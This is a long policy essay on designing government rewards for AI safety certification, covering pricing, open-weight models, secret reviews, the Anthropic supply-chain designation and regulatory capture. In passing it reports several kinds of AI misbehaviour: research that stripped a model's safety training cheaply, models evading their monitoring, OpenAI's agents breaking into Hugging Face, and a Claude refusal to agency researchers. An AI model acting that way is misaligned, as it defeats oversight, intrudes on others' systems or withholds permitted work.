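A preference for certified developers in public contracts gives one developer work that another would have won. The scheme is working as intended if the loser failed the safety tests, but if the loser was just as safe and couldn't afford the tests, the scheme has only protected the winner from a competitor. Outsiders will struggle to tell these cases apart, because the loser has no certificate in either case.

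One way to separate them is to ask whether the certifier would have given the same answer to a developer with the same safety record that was ten times larger, kept its weights private or had never criticised the government. Size thresholds and nationality rules obviously fail this test. Prices, queues, technical criteria and official discretion can fail it too, but those failures are harder to spot in the text of a law.

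### A flat price and a proportional one

Suppose the reward is a credit worth 25% of a developer's yearly safety spending. The table compares a flat certification price of $20M with a price of 5% of that spending. All of these figures are invented.

| Safety spending | Reward | Gain at a flat $20M | Gain at 5% of safety spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400M | $100M | +$80M | +$80M |
| $40M | $10M | −$10M | +$8M |
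| $4M | $1M | −$19M | +$0.8M |

At the flat price of $20M, only the largest developer joins, because the credit exceeds that price only for developers that spend more than $80M a year on safety. The other two never apply, so they would not appear in any list of refusals. At the proportional price, all three gain, and the largest gains the same amount as it does at the flat price.

But the smallest developer now pays only $200,000, and if the certifier has no other money, it can afford only a much weaker check. Suppose an expert costs $10,000 a week and each week of work has an independent 2% chance of finding a particular dangerous flaw. The $200,000 pays for 20 weeks, which gives about a 33% chance of finding the flaw, so a flawed model would have a two-in-three chance of passing. The middle developer's $2M pays for 200 weeks, which raises the chance of finding it to about 98%. A rich developer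 that spent only $4M on safety would get the same weak check as the smallest developer, even if it had the most powerful model on the market.

It would be better to give every developer the same assessment but vary the price. Three full assessments cost $60M, or about 13.5% of the three developers' combined safety spending. If each paid that share of its own safety spending into a common fund, they would gain about $46M, $4.6M and $460,000, so all three would still join. The largest developer would probably complain about paying for its rivals' assessments. The charge would also discourage safety spending, since each extra dollar would earn 11.5 cents instead of 25. The government could avoid that by basing the charge on revenue or total AI spending.

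### Waiting for an assessor

A small developer that can afford the fee may still have to wait for an assessment. Suppose the country's certifiers can complete 12 assessments a year and the large developers have already booked 10 of them for their next models. If three newcomers apply, one has to wait until the following year, although nobody has judged it unsafe.

Amuse on X, an opinion newsletter, complains that under the FRONTIER Act a company with $5 billion in revenue can keep an assessor on retainer and absorb a delay, whereas a laboratory with 12 engineers may run out of money. It proposes that assessors publish their waiting times and that Congress consider letting a developer take valid evidence from one assessor to another. Portable evidence would help, provided the developer had to hand over the whole file, including any failures.

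Waiting for an assessment does less harm when the reward is a tax credit, because once a developer passed, the government could backdate the credit to the day it received the complete application. The government can't do the same for a public contract that a rival has already won, so a scheme that rewards developers with contracts should reserve some assessments for first-time applicants.

### What happened when other laws raised fixed costs

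The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 popular websites used for jobs such as advertising and counting visitors. In the week after the law took effect, websites' use of these suppliers fell by 15% for visitors in the EU. Websites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, particularly those owned by Google and Facebook, and market concentration rose by 17%. Both changes had faded overall by the end of the year, but the law's effect persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

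Janssen and colleagues (2022) found a larger effect in Google's app store. They estimated that the GDPR drove out about a third of available apps and halved the number of new apps entering in the following quarters.

Frontier AI looks more like the cement industry, where a few producers each spend heavily before selling anything. The economist Stephen Ryan (2012) studied how the 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act affected American cement makers. He estimated that the amendments made entering the industry much more expensive, which cost the cement market between $810 million and $3.2 billion. Ryan's model showed that existing producers gained from the amendments because fewer competitors entered. An analysis that counted only compliance costs would have concluded that these producers lost.

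The comparison has limits because these laws were compulsory, whereas an AI developer can keep trading without paying for certification. But customers could start to treat the certificate as a requirement. Websites may have dropped small suppliers in 2018 to limit their own legal risk, and a bank's lawyers could rule out uncertified AI developers for the same reason.

The fee itself is a larger burden for a small developer than for a large one. A $20M fee is nearly 7% of the $300M that the start-up in the draft-criteria example had spent on AI, but less than 0.1% of the $30 billion its large competitor had spent. For both, chips are a much bigger obstacle to entry than the fee. The studies are a good reason to expect some shift, perhaps temporary, towards the largest firms, but they can't be used to predict its size in AI.

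### Developers that publish their weights

An open-weight developer can meet most of the draft criteria. But once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot monitor how they use the model, cut off an abusive user, fix every copy or withdraw the model. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes a federal law that would let officials order a developer to recall a deployed model in an emergency, an order that an open-weight developer could not carry out.

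Whether it is fair to require these abilities depends on what the model can do. If outside experts find that a model gives no serious help with weapons or hacking, nobody needs to be able to recall it for those reasons, and a recall criterion would exclude the developer only because of how it releases the model. The EU's AI Act similarly exempts free and open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

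Releasing the weights of a dangerous model poses a real risk because users can remove the safeguards. Gade and colleagues (2023) stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B model for less than $200. Certifiers should therefore give refusal training little credit when they examine open-weight models.

Other safeguards may last longer. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed texts related to biological threats from the training data before they trained a model, and the model resisted extensive retraining on such texts. It could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and it was far smaller than a frontier model. Even so, the work suggests how an open-weight developer might pass a criterion based on retraining attacks.

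Supporters of open release point to benefits besides outside scrutiny. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient records to another company, and start-ups can build on it without depending on a competitor. Open weights also help with certification, because an assessor can keep a copy of the exact model it certified and re-examine it later. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that open models should be judged by how much danger they add to what people can already do with tools such as web search, but found that the research so far was too weak to determine this.

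Critics reply that a mistake about open weights is permanent. They could also object to measuring each open model's added danger against the previous release, as supporters would. If each model gives 10% more help with an attack than the last, no single release looks alarming, but after ten releases the help has grown to about 2.6 times its original level. A certifier should therefore measure each model against a fixed baseline, such as what a skilled person could achieve with a library and a search engine.

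With that baseline, excluding an open model that fails the attack tests is justified. Excluding every open-weight developer is not.

### A review with undisclosed criteria

A developer can't prepare for criteria it hasn't seen. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, required officials to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

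The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, which could be well before the public does, though press accounts, including one by Semafor, often describe them as coming before the model's release.

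The order does not authorise a mandatory licence, and it creates no rights that companies could enforce in court. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but notes that it sets up significant machinery, including the classified benchmarks and the review before release.

Officials finished the framework by their 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The White House then previewed it to selected technology companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that these meetings generally left out smaller and open-source developers, and that more than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to ask for the framework to be published. It was still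 unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and no later publication has come to light.

ARI, which helped lead the letter, claims that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Outsiders cannot easily check this claim while the criteria stay secret. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praises the White House accord but says companies still don't know when or on what grounds the government may intervene.

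There are good reasons to keep the test questions in such a review secret. A test of hacking ability may contain working attacks, and developers could train their models on published questions. Semafor's columnist adds that the review's real use is to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. But none of these reasons justifies hiding who may apply, how long a review takes, what happens to a model that crosses the threshold or how a developer can object.

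If a reward depended on the review, secret criteria would be expensive for the companies left out of the preview. Suppose each attempt costs $20M and the reward is worth $30M. A developer that has seen the criteria passes 90% of the time, so it expects to spend about $22M to pass and to gain about $8M. A developer that has to guess could be just as safe, but it passes half the time, so it expects to spend $40M and lose $10M.

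Semafor also cites a Politico report that the review would cover only the top products of American developers and exempt cheaper software. The exemption spares smaller companies some work for now, but if customers came to see the review as a mark of quality, it would keep those companies from earning that mark.

### The designation of Anthropic

A government can also exclude a developer because it dislikes how the developer behaves in a dispute. The courts are still deciding whether the Pentagon did this to Anthropic in 2026.

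According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, asked in the autumn of 2025 for the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

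On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply its models as essential to national security. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. Formal designations under two laws followed in early March.

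Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. The California court ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, had given the company no hearing beforehand and had broken the law it relied on. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum written after two of the three challenged actions. The government had withdrawn its main technical claim, that Anthropic could access its models after delivery. But the court accepted that the Pentagon could choose whichever AI supplier it liked.

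On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind it, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, defines supply chain risk more broadly. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority did not require hostile intent, because the way Anthropic trained Claude could limit military operations anyway. The majority also found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy. The California court had drawn the opposite conclusion about motive from the same basic facts.

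The government's concern deserves some weight. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. According to the California court, that agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The dissenting appeals judge thought the second law also required malicious intent.

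On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided when Morse wrote. In the meantime, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors that the upheld designation still applies to Pentagon contracts, while an injunction blocks the other designation.

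The dispute shows a problem with rewarding developers through public contracts, although it did not involve a safety certificate. A certifier might count Anthropic's two restrictions as responsible conduct, but the appeals court let the Pentagon treat them as a security risk. A developer could therefore lose contracts because of the same conduct that earned it the certificate. Legislators would have to decide whether the certificate or the security finding prevails, or offer certified developers a reward that does not depend on procurement.

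They should also specify what happens when officials skip a required step. The appeals court accepted that the Pentagon had not followed the mandatory procedure before the designation, but called the error harmless. A certification law could void any refusal made without first giving the developer notice, reasons and a chance to reply. That would not stop officials from using a different law. As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out, the government needed to win only one of the two cases to put Anthropic's customers at risk.

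Political disputes can also affect the certifier. *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Collin Burns lost his job as head of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, after four days. White House officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to Anthropic, where he had worked. That concern is legitimate for an examiner, but Burns had already given up his Anthropic shares. A published conflict-of-interest rule would have made it easier to tell an ethical objection from a political one.

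### When cooperation breaks competition law

Certified developers will need to work together on safety, and competition law limits how they do it. In the United States, courts treat agreements between competitors to fix prices or divide up customers as illegal regardless of their effects. Courts usually judge other agreements by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, says developers could usefully test each other's models, report accidents and near misses to each other, or share computing power for safety work. These activities are fairly easy to defend if the companies don't discuss prices, customer lists or launch plans. But the possibility of an investigation may still deter companies from cooperating, and Anthropic asked US regulators in 2024 to explain what they would permit.

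An agreement to pause development together is riskier, because it restricts output. American courts have been unsympathetic to the defence that such a restriction protects the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. A safer design would have the certifier publish the condition for a pause and each developer separately promise the certifier to pause when it is met. The developers would then not need to agree on anything with each other.

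Certified developers shouldn't agree with each other to stop at the certified minimum. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million after they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Certified AI developers could similarly agree not to offer stronger safeguards than certification requires.

Competitors can also misuse a safety standard. In the 1970s an official of a dominant maker of boiler safety devices sat on a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He helped produce a letter suggesting that a small rival's device did not meet the society's safety code, and his company's sales staff used the letter to discourage customers from buying it. The Supreme Court held the society itself liable in 1982. A certifier that lets one developer's employees judge another's model risks the same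 liability, as do certified companies that jointly refuse to supply chips or cloud services to an uncertified rival.

The White House's encouragement does not by itself make the signatories' agreements at the accord's regular meetings lawful. Congress could give them more certainty. An existing law limits the damages that some research ventures and standards bodies can face if they notify the authorities in advance, and Felstead suggests building on such frameworks. Any new protection should cover only named safety activities and require the companies to let qualified newcomers take part.

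### A checklist against exclusion

A government could test a draft scheme against these six conditions before offering any reward:

1. The certifier publishes every criterion, threshold and consequence at the same time for everyone. It keeps only test questions and dangerous details secret.
2. The certifier has a fixed deadline, such as 120 days from a complete application. If it is late and the developer later passes, the developer gets the reward from the date of the application.
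3. A refusal names the criterion that the developer failed and describes the evidence. It has no effect until the developer has had a chance to reply.
4. The developer can appeal to a panel that did not take part in the decision and can order a new examination by different experts. If officials act in an emergency, they have to justify themselves quickly. Under ARI's plan an emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.
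5. Developers pay into a common fund according to their revenue or total AI spending, and every model of similar capability gets an equally thorough examination.
6. The certifier publishes yearly figures on applications, withdrawals, waiting times, refusals and successful appeals, grouped by company size and method of release. It also counts the eligible developers that never applied and asks them why.

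The clearest warning in the yearly figures would be several years without a new certificate holder while new developers kept entering the market. It would also be a bad sign if small applicants faced long waits, or if many of them withdrew after learning the price.

Pass rates will be hard to interpret with so few applicants. Suppose all five large developers pass but only three of six small ones do. If size had no effect on which three developers failed, all three would still be small about 12% of the time. The certifier should then have different experts re-examine the three refused models, without telling them who built each one or how the first team ruled.

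## Keeping incumbents from writing the rules

Blind re-examination can show whether a certifier applied its criteria evenly, but not whether the criteria were fair. The developers that would gain most from favourable criteria also know the most about the subject.

### When a policy counts as captured

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which works mainly for its benefit. A few companies each gain a lot from a favourable rule, while the cost to each customer or taxpayer is too small to be worth fighting. He listed what companies want from the state: money, barriers against new competitors, measures against rival products, and fixed prices. Established companies often prefer barriers over subsidies, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who share it. They may accept a subsidy if the government has an acceptable way to limit who receives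 it, and a safety certificate could serve that purpose.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), ask for much more proof than Stigler did. They define capture as regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directs away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should state what the public interest requires, show that the policy shifted away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that action by the industry could plausibly have caused the shift. A rule that benefits a company is weak evidence of capture, because companies sometimes want what the public wants.

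Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no rule, from weak capture, where the rule still helps the public but less than it should.

### What members would want

Members of a reward scheme would like a generous reward, a standard they already meet and a way to keep newcomers out. But a standard that is easy for members to meet is usually easy for newcomers too. Members can get around this by having their own practices written into the standard. If it required a safety department of 30 people, a large developer would already comply, while a start-up with 45 employees would have to grow by about two-thirds without necessarily becoming any safer.

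The type of reward affects how much certified developers gain from keeping others out. Suppose, with invented figures, that the government divides a fixed $250M a year equally among them. Five developers get $50M each. If a sixth joins, each gets about $41.7M, so the original five together lose almost $42M a year. An uncapped tax credit gives them less reason to exclude a newcomer because its credit doesn't reduce theirs, although customers may value the certificate less once more companies hold it. Certified developers would then have more reason to lobby for a higher rate, which none of them would have to pay for.

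### How influence reaches the rule-makers

Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). The experts came from government, research and civil society, mostly in the United States, and none worked for a company that developed general-purpose models. Agenda-setting, or steering what policymakers discuss, came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and information management in nine.

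Most of the experts did not think American AI policy was already captured. The majority worried that industry would secure weak regulation or none, whereas Stigler described the opposite, with incumbents seeking strict rules to shut out rivals. The experts also named 14 goals for regulation, so even the first step of Carpenter and Moss's test is hard to complete for AI.

The study is small and fairly old. The interviewer showed the experts a table of possible channels before asking which ones mattered, which may have raised the counts. The counts also measure how many experts had noticed a channel, not how much policy it had changed. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) studies government complicity as well as industry interference. This is useful because an administration in a hurry to announce something has its own reasons to let companies write the terms.

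Lobbying is the easiest channel to measure. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. A reward scheme could easily make more lobbying worthwhile. If five members each received $50 million a year, a 10% increase would bring them a combined $25 million a year, more than those three companies spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026. But POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight, so the totals don't show what the lobbyists asked for.

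Large companies also get meetings that others do not. Semafor's *Sam Altman goes to the Hill as OpenAI preps policy framework* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was due to see the speaker of the House, the minority leaders of both chambers and Senator Bernie Sanders, among others, around one day in June 2026.

Officials need technical expertise, and the companies have it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn for expertise to dominant technology companies, which have their own interests. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 sets of proposed rules and requests for information from US federal agencies. They found that universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did in comments of equal length, contrary to the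 fear that companies bury officials in technical evidence. Trade associations also cited more sources than individual companies did, especially legal sources.

This is good evidence against one mechanism but weak evidence about influence in general. The researchers counted citations without measuring whether officials acted on them, and they left out reports that commenters attached to their submissions. Nobody can cite what a developer knows about its own unpublished models, which is its real advantage.

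Companies can also write the first draft of a standard. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer announces that the company will work with other frontier labs on industry standards, with or without government support. He hopes that OpenAI's framework for reporting incidents can inform federal policy. Somebody has to write a first version, and OpenAI has had more incidents to learn from than most developers. But officials who start from that text will be working from a description of OpenAI's existing practices. An official standards committee has the same problem if most of its engineers work for member companies.

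Staff movement between government and industry is common but harder to interpret. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) mentions that Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, once worked at the White House National Security Council. She worked on entrepreneurship and public diplomacy there, so she was hardly a regulator moving to a company she had overseen. Studies of other agencies disagree about how the prospect of an industry job affects officials' decisions. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. DeHaan and colleagues (2015) found that lawyers who left the US securities regulator to defend companies had tended to enforce the rules more strictly before leaving, perhaps to demonstrate their skill. An official hoping for a job at an AI company might try to impress it through either leniency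 or strictness.

Research funding is a slower route to influence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a large majority of academic computer scientists have at some point taken money from big technology companies or worked for them. It also criticises a prominent policy paper for not making its authors' conflicts of interest clear. These ties don't show that any particular finding is wrong, but they do mean that a government will find few neutral experts to write its criteria.

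Future certifiers may also lobby, but their interests differ from those of developers. A certifier gains from frequent examinations, mandatory certification and few competitors. Lobbying by certifiers could make a scheme too elaborate, while lobbying by developers is more likely to make it too weak.

### Fathom and SB 813

California offers an unusually open example of a would-be certifier backing a certification bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) analyses the bill that became SB 813, which at the time called certifiers MROs. It describes the bill's sponsor, Fathom, as "an entity with hopes of becoming an MRO". Fathom told the committee that probably only a handful of organisations could qualify, and counted itself among them. Three advocacy groups complained that perhaps only Fathom could meet the requirements.

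Fathom stood to gain a great deal from the March 2025 text. The attorney general had to designate at least one certifier and could not modify a certifier's plan. Applicants would audit their own independence from the industry. Certified developers would get strong legal protection, giving developers a good reason to become certifiers' customers.

The bill then moved away from Fathom's interest. McNerney, its author, accepted amendments that required conflict-of-interest rules, under which certifiers would report on their boards and donors and disclose their income from certificates. The legal protection was narrowed and later removed, and the final Act does not require any developer to hire an assessor.

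There is also a reasonable public-interest explanation. The committee called independent evaluation by experts "a strong policy aim" while attacking the legal protection. Too few people can do this work, so Fathom's claim about the handful may have been true. Fathom is a nonprofit that says it takes no corporate donations, including from frontier labs. It could still want income and importance, but it is not the regulated industry that Carpenter and Moss had in mind.

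Fathom therefore had a motive and acted on it, but the final law does not show the shift that a finding of capture requires. The rules the state writes for choosing assessors will be a better test. If almost no organization except Fathom meets the qualifications, the complaint will deserve another look.

Fathom's idea now appears in a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act. The bill lists six grounds for revoking a certifier's licence, and five of them closely resemble the five in the March 2025 text of SB 813. The resemblance suggests that the design spread, though it does not show who drafted the federal version. Fathom has welcomed the bill and says that it developed and championed this model of verification.

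Ball, who was at Fathom when he proposed private certifiers, argued that a central government regulator would face pressure from other groups as well as AI companies. He named lawyers and people working in health care, education and the media, whose incomes AI may threaten. He has a point, because a teachers' association could press for criteria that keep AI out of schools whether or not it is dangerous there. But private certifiers could face such pressure too, and the argument served the interests of Fathom, which hoped to become a certifier.

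### OpenAI and the federal rules

OpenAI's position on regulation has changed more than once. In March 2025, Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) observed that leading AI companies had stopped "begging for regulation" and now talked about growth and beating China. On 9 September 2026, Lehane called for mandatory national safety rules and asked Congress to act before it adjourned. He also endorsed SB 813 and three other California bills. He acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously supported some of these bills and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities.

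A few days later, he told lawmakers at a meeting that he supported the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as support for parts of the bill, and as the first time OpenAI had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment.

OpenAI could gain from such a law in several ways. One national rule could replace several state laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the office of Representative Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, said it would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. Audits cost a rich company relatively little. A moderate audit law may also have looked like a good outcome by September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and Sanders had proposed that the public take half the equity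 of the frontier labs. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) comments that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind.

But there is little sign so far that OpenAI's September campaign changed any text. The FRONTIER Act already contained the audits when its sponsors introduced it in July. The California bills had already passed the legislature when OpenAI endorsed them. Trahan's November outline would let stronger state laws survive, a move away from the single national rule that would suit a large developer. OpenAI may have influenced earlier drafts in private, but that would need separate evidence.

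The public interest also explains the audits quite well. At the conference Saxena covered, Representative Sam Liccardo said that disclosure and outside audits had support from both large developers and safety advocates. The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", after the illegal sellers and the churchgoers who both favoured a ban on Sunday alcohol sales. Such an alliance doesn't make a rule bad, but the partners may disagree about the details, and the side with a commercial interest usually has more people to work on those details.

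Lehane wants frontier rules to apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems, and not to start-ups. That would spare his company's smaller rivals a burden, but it would also exclude them from any tax credit that Congress later attached to the same definition, as the FRONTIER Act's size tiers would.

### When the companies are right

Companies that ask for rules are sometimes worried about what they are building. Their engineers see failures before anyone else does, and a developer that wants to be careful has good reason to want its competitors bound too. Support is more convincing when the rules would burden the company, and a company that supported only rewards would deserve more suspicion. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* describes OpenAI as lobbying states for safety laws the industry can accept, but also reports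 that the safety advocate Nathan Calvin was pleasantly surprised when the company backed compulsory audits in Illinois.

Officials also need the companies' knowledge to write sensible criteria. Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as inevitable and desirable. Officials should require developers to answer factual questions, such as how often a model evades its monitoring, but choose the standard themselves. A company can still influence that choice through the facts it selects, but this is better than accepting a standard the company has drafted.

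Accusations of capture can be self-serving too. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some that come from companies and investors. A firm that profits from having no rules can describe every proposed rule as favoring its rivals. Meanwhile, POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, but Liccardo said in September that he hadn't seen a serious one reach the House floor. The Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called the FRONTIER Act the strongest federal proposal yet, and its main concern was that Congress would weaken it.

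The risk of capture should weigh more heavily against a reward than against a legal duty. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reward scheme costs taxpayers $100M and gives the public $200M worth of safety if companies don't capture it, but costs $150M and gives $20M worth if they do. The net result is a gain of $100M without capture and a loss of $130M with it, so the scheme is worth starting only if the chance of capture is below about 43%. A duty that companies have weakened until it yields just $20M worth of safety may still be better than nothing, as long as it costs less than that and does not block a stricter law. Legislators who are unsure whether they can keep companies from steering the process should therefore postpone the reward and proceed with the duty.

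### Remedies

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and the Fathom case is some evidence that it helps. The committee's analysis records the sponsor's ambition and lists the conflict-of-interest amendments. Federal lobbying reports are less useful because they give dollar amounts and subjects but not the wording a company requested. An agency writing certification criteria should publish each draft, list its meetings with interested parties and record who proposed every change it accepts. Its replies to public comments would not be enough. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

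A government can also pay people to argue against the members. California's utility regulator already does something similar by reimbursing customer groups that contribute substantially to its decisions. An AI scheme could fund safety researchers, small developers and developers that publish their weights. Outside groups already cite plenty of published research, but they also need confidential access to the internal evidence that companies show officials. A $5M annual budget would be 2% of a scheme that paid out $250M a year. Choosing whom to fund is difficult because a government could pick critics of the members who agree with the government.

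Cooling-off periods stop officials who write the criteria from immediately joining a company that benefits from them. The mixed evidence from patents and securities suggests a modest effect. They also make it harder to recruit where experts are scarce, because someone who can't work in the industry for a year after leaving may never join the government. Paying former officials for that year would make the rule easier to accept. The rule should cover jobs at prospective certifiers as well as at developers.

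An expiry date forces members to justify the scheme again, but it also gives them a chance to lobby. Congress, for example, repeatedly extended the supposedly temporary research credit. It would be more useful for the criteria to expire every two years. The reward would then stop unless an independent panel had approved new criteria, so members that delayed the revision would lose money.

Setting criteria above members' current practice is the most direct way to weaken their motive to write the rules, because they can no longer collect the reward for what they already do. For example, five members might currently give outside testers 10, 14, 20, 25 and 40 days with each new model.

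| Required days | Members that must change | Extra days of testing per round of models |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 2 | 16 |
| 40 | 4 | 91 |

The ten-day standard achieves nothing, though it might still keep out a newcomer. A government could instead start from the best current practice on each criterion. Japan's Top Runner programme does this for the energy efficiency of appliances and other products, using the most efficient model on the market as the starting point for a future standard. This approach also divides the incumbents, since the company that already allows 40 days will be glad if its rivals have to match it.

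Under this method, a developer may hold back an improvement if it expects the improvement to become compulsory, and the leader on each criterion will lobby for whatever it does best. Forty days could also be wasteful if testers find nearly everything in 20. Officials therefore need evidence that testers find more dangers under a stricter requirement. They also need to measure members' practices before drafting begins, when members have less reason to understate them.

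They could practise on the minimum standards that the White House accord's signatories have promised for January 2027. If all six companies already meet those standards when they are published, a government should not pay anyone for meeting them.

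## Renewing, withdrawing and judging the certificate

A developer can become careless long before its certificate comes up for renewal or the criteria are revised. In two years it might train several new models, lose its head of safety and fall behind a rival. The certifier needs to find out about such changes and act on them while the certificate is still in force.

### After admission

The following procedure is only an illustration.

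| Step | Trigger | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Continuous, with some unannounced visits | None |
| Incident report | A serious incident or near miss | None, if the report is prompt |
| Renewal | Every 12 months | Stops unless the certifier renews the certificate |
| Suspension | A danger the developer has not yet fixed, or a refusal to give access | Stops accruing |
| Withdrawal | Deception, repeated breaches or a fault the developer will not fix | Ends, and the developer has to apply again |
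| Clawback | Proof that the developer did not meet a condition while it was earning the reward | The developer repays the reward for that period |

A one-year term is short compared with that of the US customs programme for trusted traders, which repeats its checks at least every four years, but a frontier developer may replace its best model several times in that period. A California law, SB 53, already requires large developers to review their safety frameworks every year, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*, so the certifier could examine the updated framework at each renewal.

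The certificate should expire unless the certifier renews it, because a certifier that had to act to remove a member could put off the decision. If the certifier causes a delay in renewal, it should extend the old certificate for, say, 60 days.

Suspension is for urgent cases in which nobody yet knows who was at fault. The certifier should be able to suspend a developer's certificate the same day, as long as it gives its reasons and hears the developer's reply within two weeks. Withdrawal is less urgent, so it can wait until the developer has had the same notice and chance to reply as it would before a refusal.

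Clawback should run from the day the developer stopped meeting a condition, even if the certifier discovers the lapse two years later. A developer that made an honest mistake would repay only what it had not earned, while one that lied would also pay a penalty. If the certifier misread accurate evidence, the developer should keep the money. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel instead propose recapturing tax benefits if the developer proves unsafe.

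A government can't recover a reward from a company that has run out of money, so it could pay $35M of a $50M reward immediately and hold back the other $15M for three years. Another model is the US investment tax credit, which a company must repay in full if it sells the subsidised equipment within a year of first using it. The share it must repay falls by 20 percentage points for each full year it keeps the equipment.

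### Workplaces that stayed in the programme

The Voluntary Protection Programs, under which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) excuses approved American workplaces from routine inspections, have had most of these steps in their written rules for decades. *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the procedure. Three to five officials visit an applicant for about four days, sometimes with volunteers from member workplaces. Members report their injury rates every year, and officials re-examine top-level members every three to five years. If a member's three-year average rises above its industry's, OSHA must either put it on a plan to reduce the rate or give it conditional status for a year. Under the programme manual, OSHA is to ask a member to leave if it no longer qualifies.

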